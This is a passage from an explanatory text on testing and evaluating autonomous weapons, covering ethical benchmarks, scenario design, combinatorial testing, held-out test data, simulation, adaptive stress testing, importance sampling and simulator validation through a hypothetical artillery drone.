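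The panel must also judge each case without knowing how it ended, to guard against outcome bias. Broude and Levy (2019), in *Outcome Bias and Expertise*, tested lay people, legal experts and people with field experience for this bias. A panel chosen by one defence ministry sets a standard only for that ministry. Similarly, Goussac and Liivoja say in *Legal Reviews of Military AI* that national weapons reviews cannot by themselves settle what standards should govern these systems.

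Testers can check some things without a panel by changing one fact at a time. Adding three children to the house should never make a machine more likely to attack, and the order in which the house and the gun are described should make no difference. A machine that fails such a check is defective whatever the right answer is, but a machine can pass by being consistent and still attack when far too many civilians would be killed.

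### From the ethical governor to ASIMOV

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed software intended to keep an armed robot within legal limits. His "ethical governor" sat between the robot's controller and its weapon and blocked any shot that violated the law of war or the rules of engagement, which he expressed as permissions, obligations and prohibitions. He demonstrated it in simulation and described it in a 2009 book that drew on research for the US Army.

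A governor can enforce a rule such as "never fire outside this zone". For proportionality, it can only apply the limit on civilian harm that someone has programmed into it. If the cameras miss a family in a house, it will not block a shot to protect them.

Arkin has since worked on ASIMOV (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values), a programme run by DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency. It aims to measure the "ethical difficulty" of military scenarios and the readiness of autonomous weapons to perform in them. The programme manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible." DARPA (2024) announced seven contractors, including Lockheed Martin, RTX (formerly Raytheon), Saab and the University of New South Wales. They develop benchmarks and simulated scenarios, not weapons.

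According to The New Republic, DARPA requested $5 million for the programme, with $22 million to follow in 2025. The philosopher Peter Asaro told the magazine that ethics isn't quantitative and that people build moral character by learning from poor decisions. Rebecca Crootof, a law professor and visiting scholar at DARPA, thought it would be useful to show more definitively whether a computer can capture ethics. Some of the contractors also make weapons, which gives them an interest in where the standard is set.

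In the work published so far, a person still decides the right answer. Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, in *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, propose a score on which 0 means that the planned use is illegal and 1 means minimal legal compliance, as a military lawyer defines it. Higher numbers are percentage improvements on that minimum, and letters can record ethical capabilities beyond what the law requires. Their example is an enemy convoy between a hospital, a block of flats and a parked taxi. The paper sets out a method and reports no trial of a weapon. It is unclear what it would mean for an attack to be 30 per cent better than the legal minimum.

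In *REBAR*, Diller, Barnes and colleagues (2026) tested a simulated quadcopter in 215 set-ups where it had to find and report military assets such as a mobile radar. The set-ups varied the direction of approach, how well the target was concealed, and how many civilians were present and how close they were. The drone classified civilians, enemies and objects well and usually completed its mission. But it often marked targets near bystanders, even in the set-ups rated easy, and the researchers concluded against deploying it where bystanders are likely.

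That finding is useful, and the testers did not need a theory of proportionality to reach it. They chose a rule that the drone should not mark targets near bystanders, and counted how often it complied. The failure is not very surprising, because their listed conditions for engagement cover detection confidence, several viewpoints and consistent labels, but not bystanders.

The scores for "ethical difficulty" need more caution. In the paper's example for detecting vehicles, difficulty depends on rain, fog, altitude and the time of day. Fog makes a truck harder to see, but it doesn't make the decision to attack morally harder, as a family in the next room would. A system's score can also rise when it fails an item, so a buyer who looked at the score alone could choose the worse system. In one worked example, a system that passes every item scores 30. When it fails the easiest item, that item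 drops out of the calculation and the score rises to 50. The failure appears only in a separate confidence figure, which falls from 100 to about 66 per cent.

Combining several ethical measures into one score requires another judgement. Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, assume that acceptable measures already exist and ask how to weight them automatically. Their invented example ranks two scenarios by how favourable each is for using an autonomous weapon. The first scores 15 for protecting friendly forces and 4 for proportionality, and the second scores 8 and 10. With weights of 0.54 and 0.46, the first scenario ranks higher, by 9.94 to 8.92. Another method, which takes account of a human expert's expectations, gives weights of 0.07 and 0.93, and the second scenario then ranks higher, by 9.86 to 4.77. The weights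 depend on how much each measure varies, so casualties that were high in every simulation would count for less, which is alarming in a tool meant to find ethical risk.

DARPA also funded work at MIT and Saab that separates measurable outcomes from people's values. *SEED-SET* (Parashar, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats those values as having no ground truth, so it asks a language model, standing in for people, which of two outcomes is preferable and uses the answers to choose the next cases to test. In trials on power grids, firefighting drones and traffic routes, the method found up to twice as many cases matching the stated preferences as the alternatives did. Because the researchers had told the model what to prefer, the trials show that the search works but not whether the preferences were right. MIT News' *Evaluating the ethics of autonomous systems* reports that the team still has to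 study whether the method helps real decision-makers.

### Objections that no test result answers

Some people would object to autonomous weapons even if the weapons never made a mistake. Christof Heyns, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued in 2013 that machines with neither morality nor mortality should not have power over human life. This is an argument from human dignity. When a machine selects and kills someone, nobody has considered that person as an individual, and the machine can't understand what it is taking away.

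Defenders of these weapons can reply that artillery crews also fire at map coordinates without considering individuals. But a gunner who learns that a school stands at the coordinates can refuse to fire. Defenders can also reply that the civilians a more accurate weapon would spare have dignity too. This reply is more serious, though it doesn't show that the person killed suffered no wrong. The objection seems strongest against weapons that search for people, but the artillery drone, which searches for a vehicle, would also kill the crew inside.

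The other objection, as *Warfare* (2026) puts it, is that a machine has no *mens rea*, the guilty mind that criminal law usually requires, so the threat of punishment can't make it careful. The same work replies that a human operator chose to use the weapon and may be a better candidate for blame than the machine.

That reply works when a commander ignored a known fault, but less well when the engineers tested properly, the commander kept to the limits, and the drone still hit an ambulance for a reason nobody foresaw. Ordinary accidents in war can also leave nobody guilty. But an army that launches thousands of drones with a known error rate can predict that some will kill wrongly, even though it can't say which. The people who accepted that rate seem to bear more of the responsibility than the operator. Article 91 of the Protocol also makes the state responsible for what its armed forces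 do. Neither that nor a lower error rate will satisfy someone who thinks an individual must answer for each killing.

### A gun beside an occupied house

Suppose the drone finds a self-propelled gun in a yard, 15 metres from the house used in the earlier estimate. Smoke is coming from the chimney, and the thermal camera shows two people at the back door.

Testers can stage nearly all of this with an old gun, a mock house and heated dummies. They can score whether the drone recognises the gun, notices the house and the people, and measures the distance between them. They can also find out whether waiting is a realistic precaution. Crews of self-propelled guns often move soon after firing to escape return fire. If in most trials the gun drives clear of the house within ten minutes, and the drone has fuel for twenty, a commander would have trouble explaining why the drone attacked at once.

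If the gun stays, somebody has to weigh the expected harm to the family against the military advantage of destroying the gun. The estimate of harm is the same whether the gun is shelling a crowded town or has run out of ammunition, but the advantage is much greater in the first case. The drone has little information for judging that advantage, because its cameras don't show what the gun is firing at or whether another gun would take over.

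In a hypothetical panel of 20 officers and lawyers, 17 might choose to attack if the gun is shelling the town and the house probably holds two adults. If the gun is idle and all five family members are at home, 18 might refuse. If the gun is firing and the whole family is at home, the panel might split 11 to 9. Testers could fail a drone that attacked in the second case, but they have no basis for failing it in the third, whether it attacks or holds fire.

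The army could avoid relying on the drone for this judgement. The commander could leave villages out of the box, or the specification could forbid an attack within 100 metres of any building unless the operator approves it. Testers could then count attacks that break the rule. The army would have to forgo some lawful attacks, and an enemy that learned the distance might park its guns beside houses. A perfect test result would show that the drone follows the rule, but the army would still have to justify choosing 100 metres.

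The operator would then face the case that split the panel. Nobody can weigh harm to a family against the danger to a town under fire in the last 12 seconds of a dive. The drone therefore has to request a decision before it dives, send the estimate of harm with the picture, and keep circling until it receives an answer or runs low on fuel and breaks off.

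## Choosing the scenarios and the test data

The requirements for the artillery drone apply only within a stated operating envelope. Testers have to describe that envelope precisely, choose a manageable number of test cases, and keep some of them secret from the developer.

### Writing down the operating envelope

The simplest envelope is a list of separate limits. The drone's might cover farmland and small villages from April to October, by day or night, with visibility above one kilometre, fewer than 20 civilians per square kilometre, and an enemy that uses decoys and jamming. Such a list can miss dangerous combinations. Rain and darkness might each be acceptable but not together, because rain evens out the differences in surface temperature that make a vehicle stand out in a thermal image. Aircraft engineers define a flight envelope by the combinations of altitude and airspeed at which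 an aircraft should work, and *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) applies this example to AI components.

Most hardware's performance changes gradually inside the envelope, and engineers can use physics to predict the exceptions, such as an aircraft's behaviour near the speed of sound. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) explains that there is no such theory for machine learning. A small change in the input can change the output sharply, and the conditions that cause failures may be scattered throughout the envelope, so testing the edges of the drone's envelope is not enough.

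### Factors and levels

Testers turn the envelope into a table of factors (the conditions that vary) and levels (the values they will try for each factor). A table for the drone might look like this.

| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Terrain | Open field, orchard, village street, quarry |
| Weather | Clear, rain, mist, blowing dust |
| Light | Midday, low sun, dusk, night |
| Gun | Tracked, wheeled, burnt-out, none |
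| Decoy | None, plywood, inflatable, heated inflatable |
| Nearest civilian vehicle | Car, lorry carrying pipes, combine harvester, ambulance |
| People on foot within 200 metres | None, 1 to 5, 6 to 50, more than 50 |
| What the civilians are doing | Resting, working, passing through, fleeing |
| Jamming | None, satellite navigation, operator's link, both |
| Height of the drone | 200, 400, 600 or 800 metres |

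This table deliberately includes rainy nights and large crowds, which are outside the envelope, because either could occur after launch. Under guidance in the Defense Acquisition University's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, US test planners should likewise stress a system at least to the limits of its expected missions, and some systems beyond their normal operating limits.

Ten factors with four levels each give 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. Testing them all at ten flights a day would take about 287 years. Even then, the tests would not cover every condition, because each level stands for a range. A level such as "mist" includes both thin and thick mist, and a flight in thin mist shows little about how the system behaves in thick mist.

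### Covering every pair

Combinatorial testing includes every combination of a few factors in at least one run. The pairwise version covers every pair of levels from different factors, such as mist with an ambulance or a village street with a jammed link.

The ten factors form 45 pairs, and each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of levels, which makes 720 combinations to cover. Each run sets a level for all ten factors, so it covers 45 combinations, one for each pair. Covering all 720 therefore takes at least 720 ÷ 45 = 16 runs, and 16 is enough only if no combination repeats. Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues (2019), in *Covering and Radius-covering Arrays*, give a set of 24 runs that covers every pair for twelve four-level factors. Deleting two of those factors leaves a plan for the drone's ten, so 24 runs are enough.

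The case for testing so few combinations comes from studies of ordinary software. Slides by NIST (2024), the US standards institute, cover medical devices, browsers, databases and other software in which no failure needed more than six factors to trigger it. In one web server described in *Combinatorial Software Testing*, a single value, such as an overlong file name, caused roughly 40 per cent of the failures. Another 30 per cent required two values together, so pairwise tests could have exposed about 70 per cent. Combinations of three or fewer values accounted for almost 90 per cent.

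These figures probably do not carry over to image recognition, where the input is thousands of pixels rather than ten settings. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational testing of AI, says in its glossary that combinatorial testing allows "pseudo-exhaustive testing". But the department's guidebook, published two months later, states that such plans may not capture the range of a learned system's behaviour.

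Pairwise testing can easily miss a fault that needs three conditions at once, such as an ambulance in blowing dust under a low sun. The drone's table contains 7,680 combinations of three levels, and 24 runs can cover at most 2,880 of them. Covering larger combinations quickly increases the number of runs needed. For four-way combinations of only six such factors, the smallest plan that Colbourn and colleagues found has 340 runs.

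The method also misses faults that depend on a factor not listed in the table, such as livestock or washing lines. It will probably miss a fault that appears in one flight out of ten, because the plan includes most pairs only once or twice.

Some runs also test less than they seem to. The drone breaks off an attack after three seconds without a signal, so if jamming cuts the operator's link from the start, the run may never show whether the drone would have hit the ambulance, even though the plan counts ambulances as covered. Testers should count only the combinations that a run exercised, and repeat the others with the jamming starting later.

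The same counting can reveal gaps in data that testers already have. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines combinatorial coverage as the proportion of valid combinations that appear in a data set. Even an archive of 50,000 vehicle images may include no images of ambulances at night.

Testers of ordinary programs often measure how much of the code their tests have run. This measure is of little use for a neural network, which runs much the same code on every image. Researchers have tried counting the artificial neurons that a test set activates, but later studies found little or no link between that count and the quality of the tests, according to *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023). NIST suggests that coverage of the inputs may be the only way to judge whether tests of an autonomous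 system are adequate. High coverage is evidence that the testers tried a wide range of inputs, but it doesn't show that the drone did well on them.

### Other ways to choose cases

A **designed experiment** measures how much each factor changes a result. In its slides, NIST (2016) contrasts it with combinatorial testing, which suits pass-or-fail results and many factors. A designed experiment usually has fewer factors and a continuous result, such as the distance at which the drone first recognises a gun.

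Suppose this distance averages 2,000 metres at midday in clear weather, 1,400 metres at midday in rain, and 1,600 metres on a clear night. If the effects of rain and darkness simply added together, the drone's average on a rainy night would be 1,000 metres. If it is only 500, the combination shortens the distance by another 500 metres, which is a good reason to exclude rainy nights from the envelope.

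Testers can use a designed experiment to measure the drone's average performance in the tested conditions, and to estimate its performance between those conditions if performance changes smoothly from one to the next. As the Department of Defense guidebook points out, the performance of learned systems often does not change smoothly, so designed experiments tend to make these systems look more predictable than they are and to miss their worst failures.

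Testers who want an error rate for the drone's expected use should sample by expected frequency. If 1 in 500 vehicles in the area is an ambulance, about 1 in 500 test vehicles should be too. But 1,000 test vehicles would then include only about two ambulances, far too few to show how the drone treats them. Testers can add more ambulances, as long as they report them separately or reduce their weight in the overall rate. The rate also depends on a forecast of who will be on the roads, which could become useless if large numbers of refugees start using them.

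Stress testing relies on **deliberately chosen hard cases**, which are the best way to find serious faults. Experienced testers pick them by hand, and software can search for more in simulation. These cases can show where the drone fails, but they don't measure how often it will fail in use.

A good test plan uses several of these methods and reports their results separately. If testers mix 40 hard cases with 960 ordinary scenes, the overall percentage measures neither the drone's behaviour in expected use nor its worst behaviour.

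### Data the developer has never seen

Testing software on images it learned from proves little, even if the images are well chosen. Manual 5000.101, which took effect on 9 December 2024, therefore separates the data into four sets. The Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications* still listed the manual in July 2026, with no changes or replacement. The manual focuses on software that learns from labelled examples, as the drone's recogniser does, and excludes generative AI.

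- Developers use the **training set** to teach the model. Nobody may use it to evaluate operational performance.
- The **validation set** comes from the same population as the training set. Developers use it to check the model's learning and adjust the settings that control it.
- The **test set** measures the finished model's capabilities and limitations. It may also come from the same population, and developers and testers share it so that they evaluate the model consistently.
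- The **independent test set** has no item in common with the other three, and testers do not share it with the developers. It must represent operational conditions, allow for spurious or erroneous inputs, and include examples unlike the training data.

For the drone, unfamiliar examples might include a foreign ambulance, a new camouflage pattern or images taken through a muddy lens. If the recogniser does well on the shared test set but badly on these, it relies too heavily on features particular to the developer's collection to recognise guns reliably elsewhere.

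The ban on items common to the training and test data still allows nearly identical images in both, because "item" can mean a single image. A camera that films a van for ten seconds at 30 frames per second produces 300 nearly identical images. If the developer shuffles them and sets aside 20 per cent for testing, about 240 images of the van go into the training set and 60 into the test set. No image appears in both sets, but the software is tested on a van that was in its training data. Testers should separate the data by vehicle, place and day.

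The guidebook describes a common practice of setting aside 10 to 30 per cent of the training data for tests and reserving part of that for outside testers. But if the developer collected the reserved images, they are hardly unseen, even if the developer promises not to use them. For a weapon, the outside testers' images should come from separate filming.

Under the Department of Defense manual, the test organisations withhold the independent test set, and a "trusted agent" helps them maintain it. The testers get access to the developer's training data so that they can look for overlaps and measure how far the two sets differ. The manual also suggests measuring how well the test data match the operational environment. Testers need both measures because a set of bizarre images would differ greatly from the training data but show little about how the system would perform in war.

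An independent test set also becomes less reliable as testers disclose its contents. Once they tell the developer which images fooled the drone, the developer can train on similar ones, and the next score will partly reflect that training. Adding images over time, as the manual provides for, doesn't make the old ones secret again. Testers should move any case they have disclosed into the shared test set and replace it with a new one.

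The independent set may include synthetic images, which help with scenes that are rare or dangerous to film but can also give misleading results. If an artist gives every ambulance clean paint, the recogniser may do well on those images and fail to recognise a muddy ambulance. According to the guidebook, developers and operators typically can't tell in advance which relationships in the data a model will rely on. The manual requires test plans to define which data are real and which are synthetic, and reports should give separate scores for each.

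### Who writes the civilians and the enemy

If every test scene contains a working gun, a drone that always attacks the most gun-like object could get a perfect score. The table's four levels for the gun therefore include "burnt-out" and "none". In those scenes, the drone should normally attack nothing.

Scenarios should show civilians in as much detail as the enemy. If the only ambulance in a scenario set is a white van marked "ambulance", the set leaves out pickup trucks carrying stretchers, tracked ambulances and vehicles whose emblems are covered in mud. The set should include these, as well as an ambulance that arrives beside a burning gun a few minutes after a strike, while a second drone is still searching the area.

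Farmers work in the same fields where armies hide guns. They carry long pipes and tools, tow sprayers with folded metal arms, and may run hot engines at night while harvesting. The test set for a weapon that searches for people would need to include men carrying spades over their shoulders, because the spades look like rifles from some angles.

People fleeing a battle tie mattresses to car roofs, which changes the cars' outlines, and they may drive in columns without headlights, much as soldiers do. On foot, they may run for the same trees that hide the guns. If they scatter at the sound of a diving drone, a family may run into a yard that was empty when the dive began. A scenario in which civilians stand still in an open field would not test how a system handles any of these situations.

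Soldiers and engineers may not know the habits of civilians where a system will be used. Local farmers, ambulance crews and aid workers can describe those habits, and testers can use population surveys, adjusted for displacement, to estimate how many people to include in a scenario.

US test plans take enemy threats and countermeasures from documents that intelligence agencies have validated, according to the Defense Acquisition University. This makes it harder for a programme office to invent an opponent that is too easy to beat. But the documents may be out of date if an enemy changes tactics after meeting the drone.

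An independent opposing team should write additional scenarios. It should include artillery soldiers, who know how to hide a gun, and engineers who know how image recognition fails. The developer should give the team a list of known weaknesses but shouldn't write the scenarios, because it is likely to think first of tricks it has already dealt with.

The team should also try to exploit the drone's restraint. An enemy might put a gun between two ambulances or in a column of refugees, or paint a red cross on an ammunition lorry. Misusing the emblem is unlawful, but the drone may still encounter it. The specification has to state what the drone should do in each case, and the real ambulances and refugees keep their protection. The opposing team and the people writing the civilian scenes should work on these cases together.

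### Signs of a weak scenario set

A reviewer can often find problems before looking at any scores. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes requirements and plans for using autonomous systems as often "too broad or too narrow", incomplete or untestable. The phrase "normal weather" in an envelope, for example, is too vague to test against. A reviewer can check for this by giving two people the envelope and the same 50 scenarios, and asking each separately which scenarios fall inside it. If they disagree on many, the envelope is too vague.

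The reviewer can easily check by counting whether the test data leaves out civilians. The reviewer should ask how many scenes contain civilians, how many contain no lawful target, and how many different ambulances appear. The last count matters because five hundred images of one ambulance mostly test whether the drone can recognise that ambulance.

It is harder to tell whether the developer has seen the cases. Records of who filmed, stored and opened the files help. If a drone scores as well on supposedly unfamiliar cases as on the shared test set, it may be very good, or the cases may have leaked. To check, the reviewer can have a few dozen new scenes filmed and see whether the score drops.

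A programme office can also improve a score by deleting failed scenarios as "unrealistic". Suppose the drone fails 12 of 200 scenarios, a rate of 6 per cent. If the office deletes nine of those 12, the rate falls to 3 in 191, or about 1.6 per cent, though the drone hasn't changed. Some scenarios really are unrealistic, but the drone will have passed some of those too, and nobody has a reason to look for those. People who don't know the results should decide which scenarios are realistic, preferably before the first run. If somebody removes a scenario later, the test report should describe it, give the reason and show the score with and without it.

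## Running the tests in simulation

Flying every combination in the artillery drone's scenario table would take about 287 years at ten flights a day. If a simulated flight takes one minute and 1,000 copies of the simulator run at once, covering the same table would take less than 18 hours. Testers can also simulate a dive at an ambulance without endangering anyone. But every result depends on the simulator's models of the aircraft, the weather and the people on the ground, so testers have to check the simulator as well as the drone.

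### From software alone to mixed exercises

In a **software-only** simulation, the drone's software runs on ordinary computers while another program supplies the terrain, weather, aircraft motion and camera images. The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems recommends running the real system's exact software where practical. If engineers use a simplified copy, the results show only how the copy behaves.

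Software-only runs are good for finding faults in logic, such as a time limit that restarts whenever the drone switches to a new target. Testers can replay a failure exactly, then change one condition at a time to find its cause. But according to the guidebook, some decision software may work only in real time, so speeding up the simulation can make the results less realistic.

In **hardware-in-the-loop** (HITL) simulation, the drone's real flight computer and radio sit on a bench, and the simulator feeds them the signals they would receive in flight. This exposes timing problems, such as a processor that overheats and skips images, or a radio that needs four seconds to reconnect when the software allows for one. If the simulated images go straight into the computer, the test does not cover the camera or the effect of mud on its lens. HITL can also mean human-in-the-loop testing, in which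 a real operator works with a simulated system, so readers of a test report should check which meaning applies.

Testers can also combine real and simulated sensor data during a flight. *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (2025) describes a "world-in-the-loop" method that does this for drones. With such a method, a drone flying in real wind could dive at a simulated ambulance in its video feed.

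The largest exercises combine live, virtual and constructive forces. In the **live** part, real people use real equipment. In the **virtual** part, real people operate simulated equipment, and in the **constructive** part, simulated people operate simulated equipment. For example, one real drone might fly over a range while soldiers at consoles control three simulated drones and a computer moves an enemy battery and 200 refugees.

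Such an exercise can expose problems that don't arise with a single drone. Two drones may attack the same gun, or an operator watching four videos may miss the one that shows a school bus. The guidebook suggests starting with mostly constructive forces and adding virtual and live ones as the system matures.

The three parts have to show the same events at the same time. The real drone's camera cannot pick up the constructive refugees, so someone has to insert them into its video. If the position of a simulated lorry travelling at 20 metres per second arrives half a second late, the lorry appears 10 metres from where it should be, which could turn a hit into a miss.

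Results from different kinds of simulation are hard to combine. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) attributes part of the difficulty to contractors, developmental testers and operational testers pursuing different objectives at different levels of realism. Adding all their runs together can be badly misleading. If the drone passes 99,990 software-only runs and fails 3 of 10 live flights, the combined failure rate is 3 in 100,000, which hides a serious problem in the live flights.

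### Adaptive stress testing

Random simulation rarely makes a well-designed system fail. Testers can force a failure by simulating a hurricane, but that tells a commander little about ordinary use. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely sequence of events that ends in a failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, treat the search as a game in which a learning algorithm plays against the system. For the drone, the game would have these parts:

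- **State:** everything the simulator tracks at a given moment, including the drone's position, the vehicles around it, the dust in the air and the condition of the radio link.
- **Action:** the disturbance that the algorithm chooses for the next moment, such as a gust, a jump in the satellite position or a turn by an ambulance driver. The drone's own software then responds as it normally would.
- **Reward:** the points that the algorithm tries to maximise. Each disturbance adds the logarithm of its probability, which is lower for less likely disturbances. A run that ends in a failure earns a large fixed bonus, and a run that ends without one loses points according to how far it was from failing.

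The logarithms let the algorithm compare whole sequences, because adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. Suppose one route to a failure needs a single gust with a probability of 1 in 1,000, and another needs three independent disturbances with a probability of 1 in 5 each. The first route adds about −6.9 points and the second about −4.8, so the second, with a probability of 1 in 125, scores higher. The bonus has to be large enough that an unlikely failure always scores higher than a likely success.

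Testers have to define failure and a way to measure how close each run comes to it. If the failure is an impact too near the edge of the box, they can measure this in metres. If it is an attack on an ambulance, they could use the gap between the software's confidence that the ambulance is a gun and the threshold at which it attacks. Without such a measure, a near miss scores the same as a completely safe run, and the algorithm has little to guide its search.

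Lee and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of the disturbances it has tried. It uses most of its runs on promising branches and some on branches it has rarely explored. The method chooses the seeds, or starting numbers, for the simulator's random-number generator, so testers can reproduce a failure by using the same seeds again. Because it doesn't need access to the system's inner workings, government testers could use it on software that a supplier won't open to them.

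Lee and colleagues tested a prototype of ACAS X, which warns airline pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. They counted it as a failure when two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Their search algorithm found a failure in 18 of 100 searches with two aircraft and in 25 of 100 with three. In a separate comparison with two aircraft, random simulation found no failures in the same computing time.

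Some of the two-aircraft failures occurred because the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds the simulated pilots took to respond. In some of the three-aircraft failures, all the aircraft received conflicting messages, and the system assigned them the same climb rate, so they drew closer without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew about this fault and were working on it.

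The 18 per cent is the share of searches that succeeded, not a failure rate, because an algorithm chose disturbances and starting positions likely to lead to a close encounter. In other researchers' simulations of about 6 million encounters, a later version of ACAS X failed in about 1.7 of every 10,000. Lipkis and Agogino (2023) warn in *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* that speeding up the search for failures can make the resulting probabilities misleading.

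Knowing the most likely route to failure doesn't give the overall failure rate either, because a system can fail in many ways. Suppose one kind of failure has a single route with a probability of 1 in a million, and another has 5,000 separate routes with a probability of 1 in 10 million each. The second kind will occur in 1 run in 2,000, even though each of its routes is less likely than the first kind's only route. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, note that failure-finding methods tend to converge on a single failure and leave the others unexplored. As with any stress test, a search that finds no failures doesn't show that the system has none.

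The failures are still useful. If the algorithm finds that dust and a late turn lead the drone to attack an ambulance, engineers can work on the fault and a commander can avoid dusty roads until they fix it.

A variant of the method compares two systems by looking for conditions in which one fails and the other doesn't. Lee and colleagues ran 2,700 searches for routes on which only ACAS X failed and 2,700 for routes on which only the older system failed, keeping the ten best routes from each search. They found 28 of the first kind and 39 of the second. After a software update, an army could use this method to look for civilian vehicles that the new version attacks but the old version left alone.

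### Importance sampling

The simplest way to estimate how often a system fails is to draw random conditions at their expected frequencies, run the simulator and count the failures. For a failure probability P and N runs, the relative standard error of the estimate is √((1 − P) / (N × P)). If P is 1 in 10,000, reducing this error to 10 per cent takes about a million runs, which would contain about 100 failures. Even then, about a third of estimates would be off by more than 10 per cent.

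Importance sampling makes dangerous conditions more frequent in the simulation, then corrects for having done so. Kruse, Schlichting and Kochenderfer (2025), in *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals*, give the standard estimator:

P̂ = (1/N) × Σ [fᵢ × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)]

Here xᵢ is the set of conditions in run i, and fᵢ is 1 if the run fails and 0 if it doesn't. Those conditions have an expected probability of p(xᵢ) in real use and a probability of q(xᵢ) in the simulation. If testers make a condition 50 times as frequent as it would be in real use, each failure in that condition has a weight of 1/50.

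Suppose heavy dust occurs on 1 flight in 100, and the drone attacks an ambulance on 1 in 100 dusty flights and never in clear air. The overall rate is then 1 in 10,000. If testers simulate 10,000 flights and put dust in half of them, they should see about 50 failures. They weight each failure by the real rate of dust divided by the simulated rate, which is 0.01 / 0.5, or 0.02. The estimated overall rate is therefore 50 × 0.02 / 10,000, or 1 in 10,000. Reducing the standard error to 10 per cent of the estimate takes about 20,000 runs with this method, compared with a million if dust is simulated at its real rate.

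The estimated failure rate depends on how often the testers assume heavy dust occurs. If the drone goes to a region where heavy dust occurs on 1 flight in 10, the same 50 failures give a rate of 1 in 1,000. More runs cannot correct a wrong assumption about how often a condition occurs.

The method can also miss a whole kind of failure. As Delecki and colleagues explain, the estimate is unbiased if the simulation can produce every condition in which the system could fail. If testers never simulate low sun, the estimate will leave out any failures that low sun causes. A condition that is possible in the simulation but extremely rare may also never appear. The risk grows with mission length because each second brings new gusts and sensor errors, so the number of possible sequences soon becomes enormous.

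Kruse, Schlichting and Kochenderfer measured this problem in a simulated F-16 trying to pull out of a dive while its sensors drifted. The aircraft could fail by hitting the ground or by stalling, and plain simulation put the total failure rate at about 6 in 10,000. Two standard versions of importance sampling found stalls but missed the ground collisions, and underestimated the rate by more than 99 per cent. Two improved versions found both kinds of failure, but their estimates were still 49 and 64 per cent too low on average. On simpler problems, one improved version came within 2.4 per cent on average with 30,000 runs. Plain simulation with the same number of runs would have had a standard error of about 19 per cent.

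Repeating an estimate doesn't necessarily reveal the error. In *Enhanced Importance Sampling Through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows*, Kruse, Tzikas and colleagues (2025) ran a similar F-16 test 20 times. Their best method gave almost identical results each time, but those results were about 61 per cent below the rate from 10 million plain simulations. If the drone really mislabelled 1 civilian vehicle in 1,000, an error of that size would lead testers to estimate about 1 in 2,600 and conclude that it met its limit of 1 in 2,000.

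The researchers could detect these errors because they had enough plain simulations for comparison. Testers who use importance sampling because plain simulation would take too many runs usually can't make this comparison. They can reduce the risk of missing such errors by sampling conditions at their ordinary frequencies in some of the runs, perhaps one in five. They can also use adaptive stress testing to look for kinds of failure that their importance sampling missed. A report that gives a tiny failure probability without listing the kinds of failure behind it deserves suspicion.

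*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes a way to estimate failure rates from a finite number of runs, with a guaranteed margin of error at a stated confidence level. But the guarantee applies to the failure rate in the simulator, which may differ from the rate in the field.

### Checking the simulator against reality

Validating a simulator means showing that it is close enough to reality to answer a particular question. *Validation* (Roy and Oberkampf, 2012) defines this as quantitatively assessing a model against experimental observations. Testers therefore need measurements from real flights and cannot rely on the simulator's images looking realistic.

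The first step is to write down what the simulator will be used to predict. A simulator that accurately predicts a drone's path under jamming may be useless for predicting whether its camera will recognise an ambulance. A test report that calls a simulator "validated" gives a reviewer almost no information unless it states what the simulator was validated to predict.

Testers then predict the results of live flights and compare their predictions with what happens. They should make the predictions before the flights and use flights that played no part in tuning the simulator, since engineers can adjust a simulator until it reproduces almost any flight they have already seen. Testers can also recreate a real flight in simulation. *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* describes Surrealist, a tool that does this for drones and then generates harder variants of the flight.

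The guidebook advises comparing the spread of the results as well as the average. Suppose the drone rejects any target less than 160 metres inside the boundary of its box. The specification forbids impacts within 100 metres of the boundary, so an attack at the minimum distance breaks the rule if jamming shifts the drone's position outwards by more than 60 metres. The simulator predicts an average shift of 20 metres with a standard deviation of 10 metres. Live flights show the same average but a standard deviation of 20 metres. If the shifts follow a bell curve, the simulator predicts a breach in about 3 such attacks in 100,000, while the live flights suggest about 2 in 100.

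Live flights can check the simulator at only a few points. *Validation of Simulations* explains that engineers also need to know how well the simulator predicts between and beyond those points. If it matches live flights at heights of 200 and 600 metres, it will probably predict the aircraft's motion well at 400 metres. Those matches give little reason to trust it at 800 metres, or in dust if all the live flights were in clear air.

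According to the National Academies, a computed result can differ from the physical one because the inputs are uncertain, the calculations use approximations, and the mathematical model represents reality imperfectly. Different inputs can change the result greatly. In figures that Lee and colleagues reproduce, the same version of ACAS X failed in about 1.7 of every 10,000 encounters in one simulated data set, 3.6 in another and 187 in a third. A single failure rate therefore means little unless the test report also describes the encounters.

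Testers have to account for the simulator's error in their conclusions. Suppose the drone turns away within 1.7 seconds of the abort command in 99 of 100 simulated cases, but live flights show the real aircraft takes 0.1 to 0.5 seconds longer. The real figure is then between 1.8 and 2.2 seconds, so the evidence doesn't show that the drone meets its two-second limit. Another million simulated runs would make the 1.7-second estimate more precise, but they wouldn't reduce the uncertainty about how much longer the real aircraft takes.

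### Measuring the loss from simulation to reality

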